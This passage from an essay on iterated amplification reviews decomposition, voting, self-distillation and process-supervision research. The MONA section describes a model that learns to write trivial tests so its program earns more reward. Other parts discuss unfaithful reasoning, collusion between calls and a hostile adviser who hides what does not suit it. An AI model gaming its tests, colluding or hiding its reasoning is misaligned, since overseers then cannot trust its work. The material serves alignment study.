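Explicit subquestions had looked more useful a year earlier. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Press and colleagues that a language model able to answer every part of a question correctly still got the whole question wrong about 40 percent of the time. Chain of thought reduced this gap, and having the model ask itself follow-up questions reduced it further. The follow-up questions helped the model combine facts, which does not require hiding anything from the helpers.

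### Research papers

Reppert and colleagues, who worked at Ought, experimented with questions that Elicit's users ask about research papers. Elicit had been giving a language model only the paragraph it ranked most relevant. To improve on this, the researchers ran a simple program that split the task into steps on papers for which they knew the answers, found the step that had failed, repaired or subdivided it, and tried again. They called this workflow iterated decomposition. Unlike iterated amplification, it did not include training a model on the results.

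| Question | Elicit's existing method | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? (48 cases) | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? (20 cases) | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? (135 cases) | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers (100 cases) | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains on natural tasks, but much of the improvement did not come from dividing up the reasoning. For the placebo question, the researchers wrote a program that copied their own way of reading a paper. It listed the groups in the trial, described each one, and asked whether any had received a placebo. It also asked the same question about each paragraph separately and pooled the answers. Nearly all the improvement came from this paragraph-by-paragraph search. A simple program that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 percent, though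 it described the placebo correctly only 10 percent of the time.

On the question about following the treatment, 80 percent of the old method's errors occurred when it missed information that the paper contained. In every such case, the program had chosen the wrong paragraph. The researchers therefore measured the probability that the model assigned, given each paragraph, to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If the probability was very low, the paragraph probably contained the answer. Passing on all such paragraphs raised accuracy from 53 to 61 percent, and adding worked examples raised it to 70. On the language-processing papers, the same two changes raised accuracy from 38 to 55 and then to 69 percent.

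The worked examples are what the critic would call good prompting, and they accounted for nearly half of the gain on those papers. Dividing the task further could also lower accuracy. On the treatment question, accuracy fell from 61 to 54 percent when the researchers added a separate call to discard irrelevant paragraphs, or one to fill in missing context.

Reppert and colleagues wrote that splitting the work helped mostly by letting the model use long texts. The experiments are therefore a counterexample to the critic's general claim, but they fit the exception Christiano made for long inputs. They do not show whether people can supervise answers they could not otherwise judge, because a human developer designed the steps and always had the correct answers.

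### Recursive language models

By 2025 leading models accepted far longer inputs, but they still became less accurate as inputs grew. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed a method for avoiding this problem that resembles HCH's tree of helpers.

Their system stores the input outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The main model initially receives only basic facts about the input, such as its length and opening words. It writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to helper model calls, using a loop if there are thousands of pieces. The code stores the helpers' answers in other variables, and the main model receives only short excerpts of what the code prints. If the researchers allow it, the helpers can use the same tools and call helpers of their own.

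*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the isolation between such calls mathematically. If x is everything written so far in all the calls, a function Π selects the part that the current call may read, Π(x). The definition requires

Π(Π(x)) = Π(x),

so applying the selection again reveals nothing more. Ought had tried to enforce the same rule on people.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the helpers. They varied the number of helper layers, which makes it possible to separate the benefit of the programming environment from that of delegation. The table gives scores out of 100.

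| System | Questions about code | Research across 1,000 documents | Labeling and counting entries | Comparing pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Programming environment, no helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One layer of helpers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two layers | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three layers | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

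The programming environment accounts for most of the gain on the code questions and the document research. GPT-5 alone could not take in the 1,000 documents, which totaled 6 to 11 million tokens. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94.0, higher than any of the recursive versions.

Helpers mattered more for the other two tasks, where the answer depends on almost every entry in the input. A program cannot easily tell what kind of question an entry contains, so a person or a model has to read each one. Adding one layer of helpers raised the score for labeling and counting from 36.0 to 56.0, and each extra layer raised the score for comparing pairs. Ought had looked for this pattern in its claim trees, but the difference between one layer and two was too small to detect.

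The inputs for these two tasks were 131,000 and 32,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's limit of 272,000. Splitting can therefore help even when the input fits, if the task requires close attention to all of it. But the pair-comparison test had only 20 questions, and the critic could fairly call it contrived because the researchers wrote those questions to require this kind of work.

The pattern also depended on the model. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, a second layer of helpers lowered the score for labeling and counting from 48.0 to 26.0. Zhang and colleagues attributed the drop to the syntax errors this model often made in its code, a problem that spread to the helpers when they had the same tools.

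Splitting a task usually uses more computation, so a fair test should give the undivided model the same amount. The researchers reported average costs, which only roughly measure computation because the helpers were a cheaper model. On the pair comparisons, three layers of helpers cost $0.39 per question and GPT-5 alone cost $0.16. Extra attempts would hardly have closed the gap in scores, since GPT-5 alone scored almost zero. On labeling and counting, one layer of helpers cost $0.43 and GPT-5 alone cost $0.14. GPT-5 could have made three attempts for the same price, but the main comparison did not include a vote among repeated attempts. It is therefore uncertain how much of that 12-point gain came from dividing the task.

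Costs also varied widely between runs. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs in which the system had trouble finding an answer raised the average. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the work with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports that models could "overthink", making redundant calls that caused long delays, broken formatting and a sharp increase in token use.

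Another experiment shows how much depends on dividing a problem well. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on problems made of interdependent subproblems. The model solved 38.7 percent of them alone and 50.6 percent as part of a recursive system. Using the system raised the score from 36.6 to 93.0 percent on chess but lowered it from 26.0 to 5.6 percent on mathematics. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, the system solved 65.6 percent overall and 32.0 percent of the mathematics problems.

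John Wentworth had argued that the scarce skill in any organization is defining the parts so that they fit together. The mathematics scores support him, since the system did far worse than the undivided model until people supplied hints. But with good instructions the system did better than the undivided model, which fits Rohin Shah's reply that designers can work out a procedure once for every copy to follow. The experiment didn't test the model with code but without helpers, so some of the gain on chess may have come from calculation rather than delegation.

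### A million steps without an error

Large trees also accumulate errors. With a 1 percent chance of error at each step, the transit tree would be right less than 3 percent of the time. Ought could not have each step repeated many times because people were too slow and expensive, but language models can repeat steps cheaply.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested repetition on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier researchers had found that leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

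In Meyerson and colleagues' system, each model call chose one move. It saw the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If a call gives the right answer with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

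pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Suppose p is 0.999, roughly the accuracy the researchers observed on normal-length answers. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero. If the winner needs a lead of two votes, the chance of solving the puzzle is about 35 percent. With a lead of three, it is 99.9 percent. The researchers used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model, and the system made every move correctly.

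The same voting method would make the transit tree more reliable. With a 1 percent error rate and a required lead of two votes, all 364 steps would be right about 96 percent of the time, using just over two calls per step. The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Small steps help because two calls that each make a long series of decisions will rarely agree on all of them. By the researchers' formula, the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each call.

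Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one and the errors are not the same every time. If a call is right only 40 percent of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 23 percent. When OpenAI's book summarizer mistook a request for a dance for a marriage proposal, more copies reading the same passage would probably have made the same mistake, and a vote would have confirmed it.

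Even in the puzzle, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Answers that were too long or badly formatted were often signs of confused reasoning, so the researchers discarded them. This reduced the problem, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle is also about as well suited to splitting as a task can be. The prompt supplied a complete strategy, every step had one known correct answer, and a short computer program could have solved it. Meyerson and colleagues said they had tested whether models could carry out a strategy, not whether they could think of one. In preliminary work, they had models propose ways to divide up the multiplication of large numbers and vote on the proposals, and they called the results promising. They did not know which important problems are hard to divide into small steps, or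 for which ones a good division would take too many resources to find.

### Steps a person can check

Decomposition can raise a system's performance without making its work easier to check. In a recursive language model, even the main model reads only excerpts of the helpers' answers. A person could read through a record of the calls, but the system does not require it. Iterated amplification, by contrast, was supposed to keep each step simple enough for a person to carry out or approve.

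The experiment with short questions also measured this second benefit. A chain of thought is useful to an inspector only if the model relies on it, a property called faithfulness. To test faithfulness, Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step of the reasoning, had the model continue from there, and recorded how often the final answer changed. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer and measured how far accuracy fell.

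| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

With ordinary chain of thought, the model usually gave the same answer even after the researchers damaged its written reasoning, so that reasoning was a poor guide to how it reached the answer. Its answers depended more on the written steps when the question was split into subquestions. Only answering the subquestions in isolation reduced the influence of the user's suggestion, because the calls that answered them did not see it. The final call did, which may explain why some of the effect remained.

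On these questions, isolation lowered accuracy by 3.8 points but made the reasoning considerably easier to trust. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cautioned that they could not directly observe the model's real reasoning and had tested only one model. Greater dependence on written steps also makes a mistake in a subanswer more likely to reach the final answer, unless a person inspects the steps and catches it.

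Ought had suggested a stricter arrangement, in which one model call writes out the reasoning and a second call answers from that text alone. If the second call doesn't have enough other information to solve the problem, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer. Developers can establish this from the system's design, without trusting the model's account of how it reached the answer.

Meyerson and colleagues thought very small steps would also help with safety. Each call gets little information and can affect little, so developers can audit it more easily, and calls that run separately have fewer opportunities to collude. This protects against a step that goes wrong, but not against a bad overall strategy that the calls carry out correctly, so somebody still has to judge the whole plan.

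The critic in the 2023 exchange had also predicted that written reasoning would become less faithful as models improved, because they would do more reasoning internally. Christiano partly agreed. He expected models' written reasoning on a given question to become less faithful as they became able to answer it immediately, but he thought they would still need visible steps for harder questions. He also expected models trained end to end to keep breaking tasks into pieces that people could at least superficially understand.

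The argument resumed after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released models whose written reasoning contained what the critic called weird things. Another participant cited research suggesting that language models are bad at combining even two or three facts without writing out their reasoning. The critic answered that current models can immediately answer many difficult questions, including some that earlier models had to reason through in writing. Both can be true, and together they imply that written reasoning is most informative at the limit of a model's ability, where people are also least able to check it.

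### Rewarding steps instead of results

Everything so far concerns how a finished model is used. In its 2022 essay on supervising process, Ought also wanted developers to use steps in training, by having the model imitate steps that people take or rewarding steps that people endorse. Reppert and colleagues traced this idea to a 2016 essay by Christiano on agents that do what their overseer would approve of.

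The early experiments used mathematics, where researchers can check the results. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer. According to Reppert and colleagues, feedback on steps made the reasoning more correct and easier to interpret but required more human labeling. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people grade the steps of a model's solutions and trained a reward model on the grades. This reward model picked out correct solutions better than one trained only on final answers.

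These results show that grades for steps contain useful information. They are weaker evidence about problems that nobody can solve, because the graders knew how to do the mathematics. Reppert and colleagues also expected that training on outcomes would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" unless developers built much better tools for process supervision.

Rewarding steps does not remove the incentive to manipulate the reward, either. Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards from a series of steps, so a model may learn to take a poor step now because it makes a later one score well. Google DeepMind designed MONA (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent this.

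Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program later earns a reward for passing them. Thorough tests score 6, but they are hard to pass, so the program earns only 5. Trivial tests score 2, but the program earns 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the total reward, which is 11 with thorough tests and 12 with trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards the model for writing tests using only the overseer's score, which is 6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write thorough tests.

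The training is "myopic" because the reward for each step does not depend on what happens later. The model can still learn to make useful preparations, because the overseer gives a high score to a step that seems likely to help later. In DeepMind's experiments, which used fairly simple settings, MONA prevented multi-step exploits that models learned under ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA does not help when a single step is enough to fool the overseer. It also gives up some of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. When the overseer cannot foresee the benefit of an unfamiliar move, it scores the move low and the model does not learn it. Christiano described this competitive disadvantage in his 2020 essay on inaccessible information. AI helpers might reduce the disadvantage by improving the overseer's forecasts, but MONA would then depend on amplification for its training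 signal.

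## Training models on their own slower reasoning, 2017 to 2026

The experiments in splitting tasks used amplification without distillation. Distillation is also still in use, as researchers now train language models on the results of the models' own longer reasoning. One company, Deep Cogito, calls its method Iterated Distillation and Amplification. How closely these methods follow the 2018 plan depends on what makes the slower answers better, what the model learns from them, and who or what judges them.

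### Search and intuition in board games

Researchers working on board games arrived at the same loop without alignment in mind. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced it as expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* in May 2017, five months before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. They compared it to how people learn a game, using intuition to pick promising moves to analyze and improving that intuition through repeated analysis.

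"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" (2017) describes training a neural network to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The "expert" is a slow search that simulates 10,000 continuations before choosing a move. The "apprentice" is a neural network that chooses without looking ahead. In each round, the apprentice plays games against itself, the expert analyzes positions from those games, and a new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. The expert then uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to simulate first, so it searches better in the next round.

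Anthony and colleagues tested both halves of the loop. For distillation, they trained a network on 400,000 positions that an ordinary search had analyzed. The network won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead. For amplification, they let the network guide the search, and the guided version won 97 percent of its games against the ordinary one. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but the guidance far more than made up for this. An ordinary search given twice as many simulations won only 56 percent of its games against the original version.

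The network guides the search through a bonus added to the score of each possible move:

100 × (probability the network gives the move) / (times the search has tried it + 1)

A move with a probability of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, which shrinks to 0.5 after 99 tries. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates most probable, then relies increasingly on the simulated results.

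The apprentice's strength also depended on what it copied from the search. One network learned only which move the search had chosen, while another learned what share of the simulations had gone to each move. They predicted the search's choices about equally well, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57 percent of games between them. The shares show which decisions were close, so the network can concentrate on those where the choice matters more.

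The researchers say that what a round can achieve is limited by how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how closely the next apprentice can match the expert. A loop of this kind should stall when the search stops finding better moves or when the network can no longer learn them.

In December 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero's trained network let it defeat Stockfish, a conventional chess program, while examining only 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

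In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano wrote that the system "also happens to be a nice proof-of-concept" for his own strategy. In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues called iterated amplification "closely related" to expert iteration. The two lines of work arose separately, so a later method with the same loop need not descend from iterated amplification.

Go has an external score, which iterated amplification lacks, and this score helps even a bad network. As a commenter on Christiano's post observed, one player wins a simulated game of Go even if both move at random, so the search always gets some information about what works.

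### Votes, principles and answer keys

Language models answering questions have no game result to learn from, so they need another training signal. In the 2022 paper *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang and colleagues used a vote among a Google model's own answers. The amplification came from having the model write several reasoned solutions to each question. They then trained it on the solutions that reached the most common answer. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 74.4 to 82.1 percent, although it never trained on an answer key.

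Training a language model on the answer chosen by a vote among its own attempts is closer to Christiano's plan than the board-game systems are. The model learns to reason largely by imitating human writing, so its attempts are a little like the work of simulated people, and training on their joint answer is a little like distilling a small team. But as in any vote among copies of a model, the winning answer can be a mistake that many of them share.

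*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics contest. A stick has one red end, and someone repeatedly picks a piece at random and cuts it in half. The problem asks for the expected length of the red-ended piece after five cuts. The answer is 63/256. A model attempted the problem eleven times. Two attempts gave the correct answer, but three gave 1/10 because of a faulty argument about averages, so 1/10 won the vote.

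Training a model on its own majority votes does not fix the answers the majority gets wrong. On six contest problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, a method that rewards agreement with the majority lowered its average accuracy from 5.7 to 5.0 percent, and the most common answer was still wrong on all six. Six problems is a very small sample, but one would expect this result from a method that rewards the most common answer whether or not it is correct.

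Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, applied the pattern to harmful requests, which have no answer key. If a user asks for help breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, the model writes a reply, criticizes it using a written principle, and revises it. Anthropic then trains the model to give the revised reply immediately. In a second stage, a model uses the principles to choose between pairs of replies, and its choices replace human judgments about harm in training a reward model. People wrote the principles and, in the original version, still compared replies for helpfulness.

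This method is the closest of the group in purpose to the 2018 plan, because the model learns a value judgment from its own slower deliberation. But people approve the principles only in general, and the model decides how they apply to each case. If it misreads a principle, training reinforces the mistake. Christiano wanted a person at the top of every tree to make such judgments. People could have judged most of these replies themselves, so the method saved labor without showing that it could extend human judgment to harder questions.

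Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces votes and principles with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. STaR, a forerunner from 2022, trained a model on whichever of its written solutions reached the correct answer.

A common version scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

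The amplification here is long reasoning and repeated attempts, and training teaches the model to solve reliably what it used to solve only occasionally. But the model does not usually learn to answer sooner. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* that this training tends to produce longer solutions with more checking and backtracking. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, learned to recheck its work through such training although nobody rewarded it for rechecking.

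Yin and colleagues also cite evidence that some models could already check their work and backtrack before this training, which then made them do so more often. They consider a reward for the final answer a crude signal, because it does not show where a wrong solution failed. Much recent research therefore tries to get detailed feedback from the model itself, without paying people to grade steps.

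### Deep Cogito's version

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco startup founded by former Google employees, released its first models in April 2025. The company described Iterated Distillation and Amplification as an "alignment strategy for superintelligence" on the page for one of these models, which it built on the open model Qwen2.5-14B.

The company explained its approach more fully that July, when it released four larger models with 70 to 671 billion parameters. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) describes a two-step loop, which the company compared to AlphaGo's. The model first uses computation to reason, and training then distills the results into its parameters, so that its next search starts closer to the goal. Deep Cogito argued that other reasoning models had improved mainly by searching for longer, without developing better intuition about where to look.

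The company trained the three smaller models mainly to give better answers without reasoning first. It trained the largest to improve both with and without reasoning. For that model, it rewarded the reasoning as well as the final answer, to discourage the model from digressing. It did not say in the announcement how it scored the reasoning, how many rounds it ran, or how well the same models would have done with ordinary training. Without that comparison, outsiders cannot tell how much the loop contributed.

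Deep Cogito claimed that its largest model used reasoning chains 60 percent shorter than those of DeepSeek's R1. But the company compared it with the original R1 in one part of the announcement and with an updated version, R1 0528, in another. The figure could be right for both only if the two versions reasoned at about the same length. The choice of baseline also affects how impressive the saving is, because Deep Cogito said that its model outperformed the original R1 and matched the update.

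These figures come from the company's internal benchmarks, according to VentureBeat, which reported on the release. VentureBeat also relayed an example in which the models had to decide whether a train traveling at 80 miles per hour could cover 240 miles in under two and a half hours. Cogito's model used fewer than 100 tokens and R1 used more than 200. A problem this easy is a poor test of whether the model has learned to shorten difficult reasoning.

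Anyone can download Deep Cogito's models and compare their accuracy and reasoning length with R1's on the same problems. This would test the company's claim about performance but not its explanation, because training a model on concise solutions can also shorten its reasoning. Deep Cogito also says it trained eight models for less than $3.5 million, but it built on models that others had already trained, and the total presumably leaves out that expense.

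The company took up one of Christiano's aims. It said its earlier work had focused on a training signal not limited by the overseer's intelligence, and that AI developers would need reliable ways to supervise systems much smarter than people. But the results in its announcement are about capability, and no person divides questions, combines answers or approves steps in the loop it describes. The name is therefore better evidence that people remember iterated amplification than that the method works as a form of oversight.

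### The same model as teacher and student

Three papers from 2026 describe similar loops in enough detail to examine. All three use self-distillation, in which the teacher and the student are the same model, or two versions of it, and the teacher has some advantage. The student writes a solution, and the researchers compare its probabilities for each next token with the teacher's, then adjust the student to reduce the difference. As in Hex, the student learns how good the alternatives were as well as which one to choose.

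Yin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, gave the teacher the correct solution to each problem. In an earlier version of this method, the teacher stayed fixed while the student improved, but the researchers found that this made it bad at helping the student recover from mistakes. The fixed teacher assigned a 94.5 percent probability to stopping at the end of a wrong solution, and only a 22 percent probability to words such as "Wait" at points where the student had begun to reconsider. The researchers therefore replaced the teacher with the latest version of the student after every update. They also had the model rewrite its solutions more concisely, and trained it on those that were shorter and still correct.

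The researchers tested the method on 120 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, with twelve attempts at each. They used Qwen3 models, which can either answer directly or reason at length first, and trained them in the direct mode.

| Model | Direct mode before training | Direct mode after training | Reasoning mode, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19.5% (3,922 tokens) | 66.0% (17,561 tokens) | 62.1% (18,120 tokens) |
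| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% (3,805 tokens) | 61.9% (17,265 tokens) | 60.0% (16,919 tokens) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.2% (3,085 tokens) | 26.9% (19,504 tokens) | 36.9% (17,983 tokens) |

For the largest of these models, accuracy in the direct mode more than tripled, but the model also wrote more than four times as much, so its direct mode had become a second reasoning mode. It was about four points more accurate than the reasoning the model could already do, while the smallest model's direct mode was still ten points less accurate than that model's existing reasoning. A test on another model, Gemma-4-12B, is better evidence of real improvement because accuracy rose from 56.2 to 63.6 percent while solutions stayed about the same length.

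The gains soon stopped. Qwen3-8B did best after 100 updates and was slightly worse after 200. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 66.4 percent after 30 updates and fell to 65.2 percent after 50. Qwen3-4B stayed near 61 percent when trained with the concise rewrites, but without them it peaked at 60.0 percent after 50 updates and fell to 49.6 percent by update 200, while its solutions grew longer. The main results use the saved version of each model that did best on the test problems, so they look slightly better than they would on new problems.

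A teacher can also get its advantage from extra computation inside the model. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Self-Improvement*, used Ouro, a language model that runs its input through the same layers four times before producing each token. They trained the model's prediction after the second pass to match its prediction after the fourth. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 2.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy after two passes rose from 39.2 to 47.5 percent. Its accuracy after four passes also rose, from 62.1 to 71.7 percent, because all the passes share the same parameters. On a harder set of problems, accuracy fell from 35 to 34 percent.

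The choice of student fits what Anthony and colleagues had learned from Hex. The prediction after the second pass was far enough behind the teacher to improve, but good enough to learn from it. The prediction after the third pass was already almost as good as the fourth, so it had little room to improve. The prediction after the first pass was too weak to benefit, and solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems even after training.

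Wu, Wang and colleagues removed the answer key from training altogether. Their model solves a problem, reads its own solution, and solves the problem again, without being told whether the first attempt was right. Each new attempt sees only the one before it. If an attempt corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b, the share of right answers, a, changes to

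a + f(1 − a) − ba.

Accuracy, a, stops rising when corrections and new mistakes balance, at a = f/(f + b), where f is the share of wrong answers corrected on each attempt and b is the share of right answers made wrong. For Qwen3-4B on two contests, f was 3.84 percent and b was 1.96 percent, which puts the limit at about 66 percent. The model started at 53.8 percent and reached 63.6 percent after ten further attempts.

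The researchers then trained the model on these improvements. The teacher was the original model, shown one of the recent attempts, and the student learned to give better first answers and make better revisions. After 100 updates, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 42.0 percent of its first attempts right, up from 34.8 percent before training and more than the 39.7 percent it had then reached after ten revisions. Across three model sizes, training alone added an average of 5.8 points, and training followed by ten revisions added 13.9.

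Accuracy was still rising when training ended, so the experiment does not show how many updates would help. The researchers' theory suggests a limit. In an idealized version of the training, the first attempt after n updates is as good as the original model's attempt number n + 1. More updates therefore let the model's first attempt match the result of more revisions, but only revisions that the original model could have made. On the two contests above, the trained Qwen3-4B reached 67.4 percent after ten revisions, close to the 66 percent at which the original model would have stopped improving.

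The limit of repeatedly training a model on its own slower reasoning depends on how reliably the model can tell its own good reasoning from bad. HCH is a limit of the same kind, but it depends on how well people reason when they can consult each other.

The method trains the model on the same problems used to test it, though without their answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on one contest and tested it on others, the gain was only two to three points. Their paper calls the method an "amplify-then-distill loop" and cites both expert iteration and the 2018 paper. This is one of the clearest acknowledgments of iterated amplification's influence in this line of research, though the researchers used the idea to improve mathematics scores.

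### How much of the plan is left

The table compares these methods with the 2018 plan.

| Method | Source of the signal | What people do | Whether people can follow the steps | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person with help from copies of the model | Divide questions, combine answers and make value judgments | Yes during amplification, but the distilled model may take shortcuts | The model inherits the person's good intentions |
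| Expert iteration, AlphaZero | The rules of the game | Write the rules and the search program | The search is explicit, but the network's intuition is not | None |
| Training on majority votes | Agreement among the model's attempts | Supply questions | They can read the reasoning but do not approve it | None |
| Constitutional AI | A model applying written principles | Write the principles and compare replies for helpfulness | They can read the critiques and revisions | The model becomes less harmful with little human labeling |
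| RL with verifiable rewards | An answer key or a test program | Supply problems and checks | They can read the reasoning, but only the result earns a reward | None |
| Deep Cogito | Final answers and an undisclosed score for the reasoning | Supply some of the training data | They can read the reasoning, which training shortens | An "alignment strategy", presented with results on capability |
| Self-distillation (2026) | The same model with a solution, an earlier attempt or more computation | Supply problems and sometimes solutions | They can read written solutions but not Ouro's repeated passes | None |

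Reasoning models arguably vindicate iterated amplification to some extent. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano imagined amplifying a model by splitting up questions, but also by having it repeatedly update a workspace in order to "think longer", much as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. He hoped that if a model started out close enough to being aligned, longer thinking might make it both smarter and more aligned.

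The new results also add to the evidence from OpenAI's toy experiments that a model can learn from a teacher that keeps changing. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, changing the teacher after every update helped a lot. Without the concise rewrites, Qwen3-8B reached 65.8 percent with a changing teacher and 48.0 percent with a fixed one.

But success at mathematics supports only the part of the plan that concerns capability. AlexMennen (2018) pointed out in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people often don't distinguish capability from alignment in a Go program and measure its success on a single scale. Playing better makes a Go program better, but an assistant that becomes better at planning might be either more useful or more dangerous, depending on what it is trying to do.

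Christiano's hope depended on the slow process preserving the model's good intentions. He did not expect tree search to do so if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises a similar concern, because it strengthens whatever reasoning produces answers the checker accepts. The model may begin by reasoning much as people do, but the reward does not require it to continue. Ouro does its extra computation without producing text, so people have no steps to approve.

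Approving each step might not have been enough. In a critique on MIRI's site, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system built from well-meaning parts need not mean well as a whole. The parts could carry out an optimization algorithm that none of them understood, so none could tell whether it served a good purpose. Christiano's plan at least included a person who could ask whether it did. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a model as improving itself only if the loop runs without continuous human supervision. They regard such supervision as expensive and as a possible limit on progress.

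A commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post expected a system built with safe distillation to lose to a competing system that used the same loop with unrestricted training. They gave OpenAI a 5 percent chance of building a safe, generally capable system with safe distillation in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, and a 30 percent chance of doing so in at most ten times as long. Developers have since pursued the unrestricted version. None of the experiments described here included a safe version for comparison, so they don't show how much slower it would have been.

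These methods have also been used mostly on problems with known answers. Even the researchers who trained a model without an answer key needed one to measure how often it corrected its mistakes and how often it introduced new ones. On mathematics, corrections were more common. Nobody knows whether a model's revised answer would be better than its first on a question with no known answer, such as a choice between two transit systems.

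## The arguments over reviving iterated amplification, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 a forum post titled *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* drew no comments. The reader who wrote it asked whether anyone still expected the method to work. Material from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, had given them the impression that nobody did.

### Who still works on it

A 2025 review of technical AI safety by Arb Research also suggests that no team was actively working on iterated amplification. Its entries on using AI to supervise AI cover debate, weak models that supervise stronger ones, and systems that oversee other systems' improvement, but not iterated amplification. The reviewers went through all of that year's posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, so they would probably have noticed an active team. They used only public information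 and spent about two hours on each entry, so they could have missed a small or private effort.

The startup Deep Cogito uses the full name, but for training that makes models more capable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps only part of the name, using "amplified oversight" for methods that reduce a question too hard for people to supervise to questions they can probably supervise. The goal is a judgment as good as a person would reach after understanding all of the AI system's reasons and reflecting without limit, an ideal much like HCH. DeepMind's example, however, is closer to debate, with two copies of a model pointing out each other's flaws to a human judge.

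The most direct successor to iterated amplification is a theoretical proposal that Cole Wyeth developed with Abram Demski. *Alignment proposal* describes a person, the principal, who takes advice from a slightly smarter AI adviser under strict rules. Engineers train an AI to imitate what the pair does together, and that AI becomes the next principal. Wyeth considers HCH and the earlier versions "highly unstable", and he designed his rules to protect the principal even from a hostile adviser.

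He illustrates them with a choice between a certain $6 and a bet on one number drawn from ten, each of which pays either $10 or nothing. The principal cannot work out which numbers pay. The adviser can, and may reveal only what suits it. If the adviser proves that seven numbers pay, the bet is worth at least 0.7 × $10 = $7, and the principal should take it. If the adviser proves that only five pay, a cautious principal assumes that the other five do not, values the bet at $5 and declines. But suppose the principal knows that the other five are too hard for the adviser to work out as well. The adviser cannot then be hiding bad news about them, so each has an even chance of paying, and the bet is worth

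0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50.

Extending such rules from bets to ordinary advice is an open problem. Wyeth expects it to be solvable, but puts the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25 percent even if people carry out the whole plan correctly.

### The case for another attempt

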